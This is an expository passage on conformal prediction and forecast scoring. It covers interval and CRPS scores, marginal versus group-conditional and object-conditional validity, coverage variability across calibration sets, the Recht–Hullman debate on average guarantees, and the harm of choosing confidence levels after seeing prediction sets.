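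As the number of equally spaced levels grows, the weighted score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for distribution forecasts. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the label is at most x, this score is the integral over all x of the squared difference between F(x) and an indicator that is 1 if the label is at most x and 0 otherwise. For a point prediction the score equals the absolute error, which makes point predictions and distributions comparable. Suppose a house will sell for either 200 or 400, with equal probability. A forecast that gives each price a probability of one half scores 50 whichever price occurs, while a point prediction of 300 scores 100.

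The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for a median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses the same kind of score for numerical questions about future events, with a median and the 50%, 80% and 90% intervals. The score is in the units of the label, so the paper compares forecasting systems within each question and does not average raw scores across questions.

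Users can also split the score into a part for width and a part for misses. Bracher and colleagues did this for one-week-ahead forecasts from two influenza models, KCDE and SARIMA, in the 2016–17 season. The models' intervals were about equally wide, but SARIMA had larger penalties for misses, and KCDE had the better average score, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. A better score doesn't guarantee more accurate coverage, since KCDE's 80% intervals contained every observation, while SARIMA's contained 88%, which is closer to the intended 80%.

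Other proper scores can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. The first had a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, slightly favours the first because that forecast is more spread out. The weighted interval score favours the second because its quantiles are closer to 190. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Correction*, later revised the weighted interval scores to 105.3 for the first and 88.9 for the second. If the count were hospital beds, a planner using the 95% quantile would have prepared 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with the second, so the second would have been more useful.

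### A right prior and a wrong one

A forecaster who knows how the data arise might expect narrower intervals than a method that assumes only exchangeability would give. Gammerman and Vovk tested this in their simulation, where each label is a weighted sum of five attributes plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. They drew ten vectors of weights from a standard normal distribution. For each vector they generated 100 training objects and 100 test objects, with every attribute spread evenly between −10 and 10.

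They compared two methods on the resulting 1,000 test objects. The Bayes-optimal method computes the distribution of the new label given the training data and outputs the shortest interval with the required probability. The conformal predictor uses the residuals from ridge regression. Both depend on a number a, which expresses the prior assumption that the weights have variance 1/a. With the correct value, a = 1, the graphs of mean width against confidence level looked exactly the same for the two methods, so the conformal predictor's extra protection had made its intervals almost no wider.

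With the wrong prior, a = 10,000, the conformal intervals were still valid but became much wider. The Bayesian 90% intervals hardly changed in width, so they looked as precise as before, although they contained only about 15% of the labels.

By a rough calculation, with 100 training objects this value of a shrinks the estimated weights to about a quarter of their real size. Predictions are then typically off by about 10, although the noise has a standard deviation of only 1. The Bayesian prediction is still computed as if the weights were tiny, so its 90% intervals are only about 3.3 wide and miss most of the labels. The conformal intervals are based on the ridge fit's actual residuals, and they have to be about 30 wide to contain 90% of the labels. They have the better average interval score, about 40 compared with about 130, even though the Bayesian intervals would be preferred on width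 alone.

This is a strong argument for conformal prediction when the forecaster doubts the model. But if the model is correct, the Bayesian 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the label of this particular object, given these particular training data, while the conformal guarantee holds only on average over training sets and objects. Gammerman and Vovk used artificial data because we can't be sure that a Bayesian assumption holds for real data.

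### Width and coverage on real data

Valid methods can still differ considerably in width on real data. Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, compared 90% intervals on 17 regression data sets, from 768 buildings to 53,940 diamonds. They used 80% of each data set for fitting and calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Their own method, whose initials stand for predictability, computability and stability, works as follows:

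1. Fit several kinds of model and keep at most three of those that predict best on held-out data.
2. Refit these models on 1,000 random resamples of the data.
3. For each object, take the 5% and 95% quantiles of all the models' predictions as a raw interval.
4. Stretch or shrink every raw interval around its median by the same factor, chosen so that the intervals contain 90% of the labels.

They compared it with symmetric conformal intervals from XGBoost and scaled conformal intervals from random forests. Both XGBoost and random forests combine many decision trees. They also tried a majority vote, which keeps each label that lies in more than half of a group of conformal intervals.

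| Method | Lowest and highest coverage across the 17 data sets |
|---|---|
| PCS-UQ | 89.9% to 92.2% |
| Symmetric conformal, XGBoost | 89.2% to 91.4% |
| Scaled conformal, random forest | 89.6% to 92.3% |
| Majority vote | 95.1% to 98.1% |

The first three methods all had coverage close to 90%, but the PCS-UQ intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than the conformal ones. The majority vote combines 95% intervals to guarantee 90% coverage, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that its excess coverage may explain its wide intervals.

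The comparison favours the conformal methods in one way, because Agarwal and colleagues picked the two with the smallest average width after seeing the test results. It favours PCS-UQ in another, because PCS-UQ can choose and combine different models for each data set, while each conformal competitor used one kind of model throughout. The result is therefore mostly evidence for choosing and combining models well, and it is not evidence against conformal calibration. The stretching factor in step 4 is the index of a nested family, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that a version of their method with a separate calibration set is itself conformal and valid for exchangeable data. This proof does not cover the version they tested, which uses the same data to choose the models and to calibrate.

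Setting data aside for calibration leaves less for fitting the models, as Gupta and colleagues also point out. PCS-UQ avoids this by calibrating on each example using only the models whose resamples left it out. An earlier version held out a separate set. On 1,338 insurance records, the mean width was 12.7% of the range of the labels for the new version and 17.9% for the old one. On the 53,940 diamonds, the widths were 9.3% and 9.4%. A forecaster with plenty of data can therefore hold out a calibration set without making the prediction sets much wider.

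Prediction sets with the same 90% coverage can differ greatly in how informative they are. The mean width of the PCS-UQ intervals was 7.6% of the range of the labels for house prices in Miami, 27.1% for house prices in California and 57.1% for a data set on protein structure.

Conformal calibration does not always improve on a model's own intervals. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström compared conformal least-squares intervals with the textbook ones on 6,397 wines, predicting a quality grade from 3 to 9. The wines were not exchangeable, so both methods adjusted their error level after each wine to keep the long-run error rate near 10%. Both had an error rate of 9.9%. Both also had a mean width of 2.40 and a mean interval score of 3.24, leaving out five infinite intervals from the conformal method and 14 from the textbook method. Most of the wines had grades between 4 and 7, so intervals this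 wide were not very informative.

### From one-sided sets to a distribution

Nested intervals do not directly answer a question such as "How likely is the house to sell for less than 280 thousand?" Vovk, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonparametric predictive distributions based on conformal prediction*, construct a distribution for the label that does. They replace the absolute residual with the signed residual, y − ŷ, so that only the direction and size of the error matter. For each candidate label y, they compute

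Q(y) = (number of scores smaller than the candidate's + τ × number of scores equal to it) / (n + 1),

where the equal scores include the candidate's own and τ is a random number between 0 and 1. With signed residuals from a calibration set, Q rises from near 0 to near 1 as y increases, just as a distribution function does. The p-values from absolute residuals rise up to the point prediction and then fall again, so they cannot serve as a distribution.

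Suppose the 19 calibration houses had these signed errors: −60, −33, −24, −18, −14, −10, −7, −5, −3, −1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 21, 28 and 40. Adding each error to the prediction of 300 gives 19 prices, from 240 to 340, which divide the line into 20 gaps. By the rank argument, the new price is equally likely to fall in each gap, averaged over repeated draws of all 20 houses. Three of the 19 prices are below 280, so Q(280), the distribution's probability that the house sells for at most 280 thousand, is between 3/20 and 4/20, depending on τ.

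The distribution comes from a family of nested one-sided sets. The 95% set contains every price up to 340, the 90% set every price up to 328, and the 50% set every price up to 299. Plotting the confidence levels against the upper ends of the sets gives the distribution function. Cutting off one gap at each end gives the two-sided 90% interval [240, 340]. It is wider than the earlier interval, [260, 340], because it must limit misses on each side to 5%.

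If there are no objects and the forecaster sees only past labels, the method reduces to a rule that Arthur Dempster and Bruce Hill proposed in the 1960s. Their rule makes the next observation equally likely to fall in each gap between the past ones. Vovk and colleagues extend it to least-squares regression by refitting the line with each candidate label included. With ordinary residuals, if the new object is very unlike the others, its candidate label can pull the line so strongly that Q falls as the label rises. Dividing each residual by a factor that corrects for this pull, a standard step called studentizing, solves the problem.

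A conformal predictive distribution is valid if Q at the true label is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The true price is therefore below the forecaster's 20% point 20% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Users can read off the probability of any range of prices, and they can combine the distribution with a utility function to make decisions, which Vovk and colleagues see as a major advantage. However, the guarantee is an average over objects and past data, so the right probability for this particular house may not be between 15% and 20%. The distribution also puts about 5% of the probability above 340 without specifying how far above, so computing an expected price requires a further assumption.

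Vovk and colleagues also calculated how much precision the method loses when the standard model of linear regression with normal noise is correct. They compared their distribution with the textbook one designed for that model. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. With 100 examples, their formula gives a typical difference of about 3 percentage points in the middle of the distribution and 1.5 points at its 95% quantile. With 10,000, the differences are a tenth as large.

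## Average validity and validity for the case at hand

The coverage of a valid 95% set is an average over all the houses that might come up for sale and all the past data the forecaster might have collected. Coverage can therefore be below 95% for a particular homeowner's house or for the past data the forecaster actually collected.

Suppose 90% of the houses in a town are terraced and 10% are villas. A pricing model's predictions are off by up to 20 thousand for terraced houses and up to 120 thousand for villas, with the size of the error spread evenly over each range. With plenty of calibration data, the symmetric 95% interval extends 60 thousand either side of the prediction for every house. It contains the price of every terraced house and of half the villas. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%, so the intervals are exactly valid, but a villa's interval is wrong half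 the time. The intervals for terraced houses are three times as wide as they need to be to contain every price.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be valid at 95% and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if these patients make up no more than 5% of the population. A group that makes up a share δ of the population can have an error rate as high as ε/δ. For the villas this is 5%/10% = 50%, so that example is the worst case for a group of that size.

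### Validity for groups and for single objects

Stronger kinds of validity limit how far errors can concentrate in one part of the population:

| Property | Requirement at error level ε |
|---|---|
| Marginal validity | P(y ∉ Γ^ε) ≤ ε |
| Group-conditional validity | P(y ∉ Γ^ε, given that x is in G) ≤ ε for each group G on a list fixed in advance |
| Object-conditional validity | P(y ∉ Γ^ε, given x) ≤ ε for almost every value of the object x |

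"Almost every" means the exceptions have a total probability of zero. As before, each requirement must hold for every distribution the assumptions allow, and the probabilities average over past data. Object-conditional validity implies the other two, because a group's error rate is an average of its members' error rates.

If the object is only a district and the town has five districts, object-conditional validity is the same as group-conditional validity with five groups. The difficulty starts when the object includes a continuous quantity, such as exact floor area, so that no two houses have the same object.

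### Why validity for every object is out of reach

Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that object-conditional validity without assumptions about the distribution is useless for continuous objects. In Barber and colleagues' version, a predictor with this property must produce sets of infinite expected length at almost every object, except individual objects that have positive probability. This holds however simple the actual distribution is.

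The idea behind the proof is to imagine a second town that past data cannot distinguish from the first:

1. Pick any price, say 5 million, and a tiny range of floor areas, say from 101.370 to 101.371 square metres. Suppose one house in a million is in this range.
2. Imagine a town identical to the real one, except that every house in this range sells for 5 million.
3. With 1,000 past sales, the chance that any of them is in the range is below 0.1%. Otherwise the past data look the same in both towns, and the predictor gives the same sets.
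4. The predictor has to be valid in the imagined town too. Its 95% sets for houses in the range must therefore contain 5 million with probability at least 95% there, and so with probability at least 94.9% in the real town.
5. The same argument works for every price and every small range. The expected length of a set is the integral, over all labels, of the probability that the set contains the label. If that probability is at least 94.9% all along an infinite line, the expected length is infinite.

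The forecaster can avoid this result by assuming that the distribution of prices changes smoothly with floor area. Sales of similar houses then give information about the price of the house at hand, and methods that average over nearby objects approach object-conditional validity as the data grow. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and only if the smoothness assumption is true.

### Every group above a minimum size

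Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to require 95% coverage only for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, say 10%, rather than for every object. A crude way to achieve this is to use 99.5% sets. These miss at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in the same tenth of the population, that group's error rate would be at most 5%.

Their main theorem is that no method can do substantially better. Let L(1 − a) be the smallest mean length with which someone who knew the true distribution could cover a share 1 − a of all labels. If the objects are continuous, the mean length of the sets is at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

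(1 − ε)/(1 − cε) × L(1 − cεδ).

Setting c = 1 gives the crude method. Smaller values of c give even larger sets most of the time and the empty set occasionally.

For normal errors with a standard deviation of 20 thousand, an ordinary 95% interval is 78 thousand wide. By the formula, the mean width must be at least 112 thousand to protect every group of at least 10%, and at least 139 thousand to protect every group of at least 1%. The increase is large but not absurd, though it is far larger if very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. To give a finite set, the crude method also needs at least 199 calibration houses for the 10% groups and 1,999 for the 1% groups.

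The proof relies on the fact that "every group" includes groups nobody could identify in advance. Any list of addresses defines a group of objects, and one such list contains exactly the tenth of houses that will sell for the most surprising prices. The guarantee has to hold for this list too, so the sets must contain 95% of even these prices. To make this precise, Barber and colleagues draw a huge pool of examples and treat it as the whole population. Every object in the pool is unique, so whether a house is on the list depends only on its object. A modest sample from the pool is almost indistinguishable from a sample from the original distribution, so the conclusion also holds for that distribution.

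### Groups fixed in advance

A patient usually wants accurate predictions for similar patients and does not care about arbitrary lists of dissimilar ones. If the forecaster names a few separate groups beforehand, they can calibrate each group on its own. For example, if villas are one of the groups, a new villa is exchangeable with the calibration villas, so the usual proof by ranks works within that group.

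In the town, the 95% intervals then extend 19 thousand either side of the prediction for terraced houses and 114 thousand for villas, and both groups have 95% coverage. The mean width falls from 120 thousand to 57 thousand because the terraced houses, nine in ten of the total, no longer have intervals widened to cover villas. Group-conditional validity does not always make sets smaller on average.

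The main drawback is the amount of data needed. A finite 95% interval for villas requires 19 calibration villas, and a forecaster needs about 190 calibration houses to expect 19 villas among them. Dividing the villas further, for instance by district and age, soon leaves groups with too few examples.

When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group with enough calibration examples and give each house the largest threshold among its groups. If the threshold is 114 for villas and 80 for riverside houses, a riverside villa gets an interval of ±114 and a riverside terraced house gets one of at least ±80. The method remains valid for any collection of groups above the minimum size, but finding the largest threshold may be impossible in practice if there are infinitely many groups.

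Whether these intervals are reasonably narrow depends on how flexible the collection of groups is. Barber and colleagues measure this by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For example, the collection of all balls in a space of d attributes has dimension d + 1, where a ball contains every object within some distance of a central point. If the dimension is far below δn/log²n, where n is the number of calibration examples, the intervals are close to the narrowest of their kind. If the dimension is at least about twice the number of past examples, validity under exchangeability again requires intervals as wide as those needed to protect every group.

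The Boston house data have 13 attributes, so the dimension for balls is 14. With δ = 10%, the quantity δn/log²n is about 12 for 10,000 calibration houses and 75 for 100,000. These figures are only a rough guide because the theorem includes an unspecified constant. They suggest that guarantees for all neighbourhoods of similar houses need far more data than guarantees for villas and terraced houses.

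### Weights instead of groups

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès generalised groups to weights. They choose a class of functions w in advance and ask that, for every w in the class that is never negative,

E[w(x) × (1 if Γ^ε misses y, otherwise 0)] ≤ ε × E[w(x)].

A weight of 1 for villas and 0 for other houses gives the group guarantee for villas. If w is the floor area, the houses with wrong intervals account for at most 5% of the total floor area on average. Weights can also describe a different population. If villas become twice as common relative to terraced houses, a weight of 2 for villas and 1 for terraced houses gives validity for the new mix, as long as prices for each kind of house stay the same.

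Their method replaces the single calibration threshold with one that varies with the object. It fits this threshold to the scores by quantile regression on a few chosen features, such as house type and floor area. The functions w are the weighted sums of these features.

The guarantee comes from the unequal penalties of quantile regression, which at the 95% level are 0.95 per unit for scores above their thresholds and 0.05 for scores below. Raising all the thresholds slightly, in proportion to w, reduces the penalty on the examples above by 0.95 times their total weight and increases the penalty on those below by 0.05 times theirs. At the best fit these two amounts balance, apart from the few scores exactly on their thresholds, so the examples above have about 5% of the total weight. If the fit includes the new example with its true label, exchangeability extends this result to the new example.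 The forecaster doesn't know that label, so the method has to try each candidate label in turn, as full conformal prediction does.

In *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi (2025) studies the simpler approach of fitting the quantile regression on the calibration set alone. This loses the exact guarantee, but Duchi proves that its coverage is the best possible in a worst-case sense.

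Forecasters can also measure how unevenly coverage is distributed, for example by training a second model to predict from the object whether the set will miss. In the town, always predicting a 5% chance of a miss has a mean squared error of 0.0475. Predicting 0% for terraced houses and 50% for villas reduces this to 0.025, which shows that coverage depends on the type of house. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops more robust measures of this unevenness and releases software for computing them. If the second model finds no pattern, coverage may still be uneven, because the model may be too poor to detect it.

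### The coverage of one calibration set

Marginal validity also averages over past data. With 19 calibration houses, the share of future houses that the 95% intervals cover depends on which 19 the forecaster drew. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) treats this share as a random quantity, and marginal validity controls only its mean.

For continuous scores, the coverage has the same distribution whatever the model and the data. Let F(s) be the share of all houses with a residual of at most s, so that an interval with half-width s covers a share F(s) of future houses. Applying F to the n calibration residuals gives n independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The half-width is the k-th smallest residual, where k is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up, so the coverage is the k-th smallest of these random numbers. It therefore has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution,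 with mean k/(n + 1).

With 19 houses at the 95% level, k is 19, and the coverage is the largest of 19 such numbers. It is below 90% only if all 19 are, which has probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. It is below 80% with probability 1.4%. So if many agencies each calibrated on 19 houses of their own, about one in seven would publish 95% intervals that miss more than a tenth of all prices, while half would have coverage above 96.4%. No agency could tell from its calibration data whether its own coverage was low.

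Larger calibration sets reduce the variation. These are the figures for 90% intervals:

| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 percentage points | 74% to 99% |
| 99 | 3.0 | 83% to 95% |
| 999 | 0.95 | 88% to 92% |
| 9,999 | 0.3 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

Hulsman proves that when scores are tied, the probability that coverage falls below any given level is no higher than under the Beta distribution.

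Small groups have less reliable coverage even when the forecaster calibrates them separately. If the calibration set has 899 terraced houses and 99 villas, the coverage of the 95% intervals has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points for terraced houses and 2.2 for villas, which had the worst coverage before separate calibration.

### Tolerance regions

A forecaster who wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can use a tolerance region. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the prediction sets then cover at least a share 1 − ε of the population. Machine-learning researchers call this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, and it is the usual form of training-conditional validity.

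The forecaster can easily find the right threshold from the Beta distribution. If she wants to be 95% sure of covering at least 95% of prices and uses the largest calibration residual as the half-width, the probability of covering less than 95% is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. With only 19 houses, no finite half-width gives this guarantee. With 999 houses, being 95% sure of at least 90% coverage means using roughly the 915th smallest residual instead of the 900th. This raises average coverage from 90% to only about 91.5%, so the extra protection requires little change with a calibration set of this size.

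Hulsman also shows that a tolerance region with parameters ε and δ is marginally valid at error level ε + δ − εδ, since it can fail through an unlucky draw of either the calibration set or the new label. The coverage this guarantees can be well below the true coverage. For example, the interval from 19 houses covers at least 90% of prices with probability 86.5%, so the formula gives marginal coverage of at least 78%, but the true figure is 95%.

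Duchi offers new arguments showing that conformal sets based on a separate calibration set have close to the stated coverage, with high probability over the calibration data. These results support the common practice of calibrating once and using the same threshold for many predictions, provided the calibration set is large enough.

The coverage of full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for fitting, is less predictable. Bian and Barber found in 2023 that for some scores it can be close to zero for a share ε of training sets. At 95%, one forecaster in twenty would then have almost worthless sets, although average coverage across forecasters would be adequate. Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, shows that this cannot persist in large samples if the score does not grow without limit and is stable, meaning that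 leaving out one training example hardly changes it. The guarantee applies to sets enlarged by an arbitrarily small amount, but the enlargement is unnecessary when the scores are continuous.

### The dispute over average guarantees

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised conformal prediction in a series of newsletter posts in early 2024. Jessica Hullman sums up the criticism and replies to it in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* Hullman is a computer scientist at Northwestern University and writes for a statistics blog that Andrew Gelman founded.

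Recht's main complaint is that marginal guarantees are often not very useful. People want a guarantee for the object in front of them, which is impossible without assumptions, and they need a very large calibration set to be confident about their own particular sets. Recht also thinks that research on the method focuses too much on coverage and too little on whether the sets are useful. With two calibration houses, for example, a forecaster can guarantee 95% coverage, but the set is the whole line.

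The rest of the criticism concerns decisions. When people act on predictions, their actions can change the distribution of the data and so break exchangeability. People can also often correct a bad decision later. Recht argues that when they can, it hardly matters whether the prediction sets were right: "What matters is whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong." Point predictions followed by corrections would then be nearly optimal.

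Hullman accepts the limitations but not the conclusion. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem, since their guarantee is about the method, but people want to know about the particular interval. She concedes that conformal sets may mislead some people more, because each set is about a single case but its guarantee may not depend on anything specific to that case. But no method captures all uncertainty, so she thinks the value of a set depends on how people use it and what they would have used instead.

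Her example is a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions with the help of a neural network. The network's own probabilities may be unreliable because it has overfitted its training data. The hospital could show the doctor a fixed number of the network's top diagnoses, but a conformal set comes with at least some guarantee, and its size indicates how uncertain the network is. The set might prompt a hurried doctor to consider a condition they would have missed, though it might also distract them with irrelevant ones. Hullman adds that Recht seems to overlook methods that calibrate separately for different labels or achieve a relaxed form of conditional coverage.

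Gelman's comment on the post gives a good reason to doubt the argument about corrections, which may hold for a series of small decisions but not for one large decision that is hard to reverse. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a candidate will get 49% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Someone who sees only the point prediction will expect the candidate to lose, but under a normal distribution the candidate has a 37% chance of winning. Another commenter points out that after a wrong diagnosis, the remaining options are usually worse than the original ones.

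Hullman supports the method with reservations. In *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* (2021), she found the strong claims for conformal prediction a little weird, given how much its usefulness depends on the user's choices. A few weeks after her reply to Recht, she wrote in *conformal prediction and people* (2024) that she often finds an incomplete measure of uncertainty more valuable than a point estimate alone.

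In a later post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Hullman criticises exaggeration on both sides. A commentary in *Nature Medicine* recommended conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty", but conformal prediction cannot provide these without further assumptions. Some sceptics, on the other hand, judge every conformal method by the simplest one and ignore those with guarantees for groups or labels. Hullman notes that even the method of Gibbs and colleagues requires the user to choose which functions the guarantee should cover.

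How useful an average guarantee is depends largely on who bears the losses. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, revisits the psychologist Paul Meehl's finding that statistical rules predict better than clinicians do, and stresses that in Meehl's problems individual predictions matter only on average. An insurer or a large bank sees its predictions this way. If a bank lends against 1,000 houses drawn at random from the town, about 950 prices will be inside their 95% intervals, and the bank can plan for the other 50. A commenter on Hullman's later post, who predicts individuals' yearly health insurance claims, reports very good coverage even through the Covid pandemic, but sees no reason why an individual patient should care about coverage across the population.

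Recht is therefore right about the villa owner, for whom an interval with 95% coverage on average may be right no more than half the time. The bank has the same problem if it lends mostly against villas. Group-conditional validity fixes this for groups that someone has specified and that have enough data. This is a substantial improvement on the simplest method, but it still falls short of what the owner wants.

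### What the holder of one set may believe

Suppose the owner of a villa in the town receives the 95% interval [240, 360]. In Neyman's frequentist view, the 95% is a property of the procedure. He advised people to state that the interval contains the true value and accept that such statements will be wrong 5% of the time. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) warns that with conformal sets, too, coverage in a single experiment for a single object can be very different from the average.

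The frequency also depends on which cases we count. The procedure succeeds for 95% of houses in the town, 100% of terraced houses and 50% of villas. Someone who knows only that the house is in the town can reasonably use 95%, but the owner, who knows that it is a villa, should use 50%. The owner may also know that it is by the river, was built in 1910 and needs a new roof. Each extra fact makes the group more relevant but leaves fewer past sales for estimating its error rate, and with enough facts the house is the only member of its group.

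When a frequentist runs out of comparable sales, a Bayesian with a model and a prior can still calculate the probability that this house's price is between 240 and 360 thousand. This probability takes into account all the data and everything known about the house, and it changes as it should when the house is unusual. Daniele Bianchi's newsletter article *Conformal Prediction: A Volatility Band in Disguise* points out that Bayesian intervals in linear regression widen for objects far from the training data, whereas conformal intervals based on absolute residuals have a constant width.

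Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to the prices of 25 houses, with an average floor area of 100 square metres and a standard deviation of 20. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 20 thousand and the prior is flat, the 95% Bayesian interval is ±40 thousand for a house of 100 square metres and ±71 thousand for one of 250. The second interval is wider because the slope of the line is uncertain, but it does not account for the possibility that prices stop following a straight line above 150 square metres. A badly wrong prior can also make Bayesian intervals miss most labels, as it did in Gammerman and Vovk's simulation.

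A forecaster can combine the two approaches by using the Bayesian standard deviation as the predicted spread in scaled conformal intervals. These intervals are wider for unusual houses and remain valid on average even if the model is wrong. But the 95% figure for the 250-square-metre house still depends on the model.

The choice is starkest when a group has very little data. With only three villas in the calibration data, the 95% set that is valid for villas is the whole real line. A Bayesian who assumes that errors on villas are, say, a few times larger than errors on terraced houses can give the owner a finite interval, but three villas are too few to check that assumption.

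## Choosing the confidence level after seeing the sets

A reader who is given a whole nested family of sets may be tempted to look at them before choosing a level. A bank officer who finds the 95% interval for the house too wide, at 120 thousand, may settle for the 80% interval, which is 56 thousand wide. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a doctor whose 99% set contains seven possible diagnoses. The 98% set would contain only three, and most doctors would prefer it.

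Validity limits the error rate only for a confidence level fixed before the data arrive, not for one chosen after seeing the prediction sets. The officer uses the 80% interval only when the 95% interval looks too wide, and the error rate in those cases can exceed 20%.

### Measuring the harm

We can measure the harm by giving each prediction a penalty of 0 if its set contains the label and 1/ε if it misses, where ε is the chosen error level. The penalty for a miss is 20 at 95% confidence and 5 at 80%. For any level fixed in advance, the average penalty is the probability of a miss divided by ε, which is at most 1 for a valid predictor. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, call this ratio the size distortion. If someone chooses the level based on the data, the average penalty can exceed 1.

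Sensible choices can cause this. In the earlier example of the town, 90% of houses are terraced, with errors of up to 20 thousand, and 10% are villas, with errors of up to 120 thousand. With plenty of calibration data, the symmetric interval is ±60 thousand at 95% and about ±17.5 thousand at 80%. Suppose an agent wants more confidence about villas, and so uses the 95% interval for them and the 80% interval for terraced houses. The villa intervals miss half the time, for an average penalty of 10. The terraced intervals miss about 12.7% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.64. The overall average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.64, or about 1.57. Using either level for every house would have given an average of exactly 1.

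### The worst case

Now suppose that someone who already knows the true label picks the level that makes the penalty as large as possible.

1. The set at level ε misses exactly when the p-value of the true label is at most ε.
2. The smallest ε that produces a miss is therefore the p-value itself, and the penalty is then one divided by the p-value.
3. Without ties, the p-value is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), and so on up to 1.
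4. The average penalty is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1).

For the 19 calibration houses this is about 3.6. It is about 7.5 for 999 calibration examples and 9.8 for 9,999, because a larger calibration set offers more extreme levels to choose from. (The sum allows ε = 1, where the set is always empty. Leaving that level out lowers the average by only 1/(n + 1).)

Nobody knows the price before the sale, so this bound is too pessimistic for real users. Someone who chooses the level after seeing only the calibration residuals can do much less harm. Even if they also knew the exact distribution of the model's errors and picked the level at which the calibration set was most misleading, the average penalty would be 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(n + 1)² for independent, continuous residuals. This is about 1.6 for 19 houses and always below 1.65. Seeing the new object as well can increase the penalty,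 as it did with the villas, if the object's features show that its residual is likely to be large.

Validity can also fail when several models each give a valid set and the user picks the smallest. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) show this in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* and propose selection rules that are less sensitive to the data.

### Fixing the width in advance

Some levels that depend on the data are harmless. Suppose the bank decides, before seeing any data, to use an interval of ±30 thousand. Three of the 19 calibration residuals are larger than 30 (33, 40 and 60), so the bank reports an error level of (3 + 1)/20 = 0.2, or 80% confidence. With other calibration houses, it might have reported a different level.

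To find the average penalty, let M be the number of houses, among all 20, with a residual above 30. The new house is one of them with probability M/20. If it is, the interval misses, the reported level is M/20, and the penalty is 20/M. For any given M the average penalty is therefore 1, except that it is 0 when M is 0. If the houses are independent and the interval's true probability of a miss is p, the overall average is the probability that M is at least 1:

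1 − (1 − p)^(n + 1)

This is always below 1. For p = 0.1 and n = 19 it is 0.88.

The bank has to keep the interval at ±30, though, rather than switch to the 80% set in the family, which is slightly narrower at ±28. Always reporting the widest set in the family that fits within ±30 raises the average penalty to about 1.3 when p is 0.1, because the new residual can fall between the edge of the narrower interval and 30.

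### A guarantee for all levels at once

One remedy is to widen the intervals until, with high probability, all of them have their stated coverage at the same time. Any level is then safe to pick, because no interval in the family overstates its coverage. Siddhaarth Sarkar and Arun Kumar Kuchibhotla worked this out in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*:

1. Fit the model and compute the calibration residuals as usual.
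2. For every half-width t, find the share of calibration residuals that are at most t. This estimates the true coverage of the interval ±t.
3. Subtract a margin, chosen so that with probability at least 1 − δ the result is below the true coverage for every t at once. This gives the lower edge of a confidence band.
4. For confidence level 1 − ε, use the smallest t at which the lower edge is at least 1 − ε.

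This extends the tolerance guarantee from one level to all of them. The simplest margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality and is the same for every t:

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 the margin is 0.039, so a 90% interval has to contain about 93.9% of the calibration residuals instead of 90%. The table shows the cost if the model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20 thousand:

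| Confidence level | Residual used, ordinary | Residual used, DKW | Typical half-width, ordinary | Typical half-width, DKW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 501st smallest | 539th | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| 80% | 801st | 839th | 25.6 | 28.0 |
| 90% | 901st | 939th | 32.9 | 37.3 |
| 95% | 951st | 989th | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| 99% | 991st | none | 51.5 | infinite |

The 80% intervals are 9% wider, the 95% intervals are 28% wider, and intervals above the 96.1% level are infinite. Someone who only wanted to be 90% sure of the 90% interval's coverage could use about the 913th residual, so much of the extra width is needed to let the reader choose the level after seeing the intervals.

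Sarkar and Kuchibhotla also tried a band developed by Lutz Dümbgen and Jon Wellner, which is narrower than the DKW band at very high and very low levels. With 300 calibration examples from NASA measurements of aerofoil noise, it gave narrower prediction intervals than the DKW band at confidence levels of 75% and above, and wider ones below that. In 100 simulations with 10,000 calibration examples each, the sets had their stated coverage at all levels about 90% of the time, as intended.

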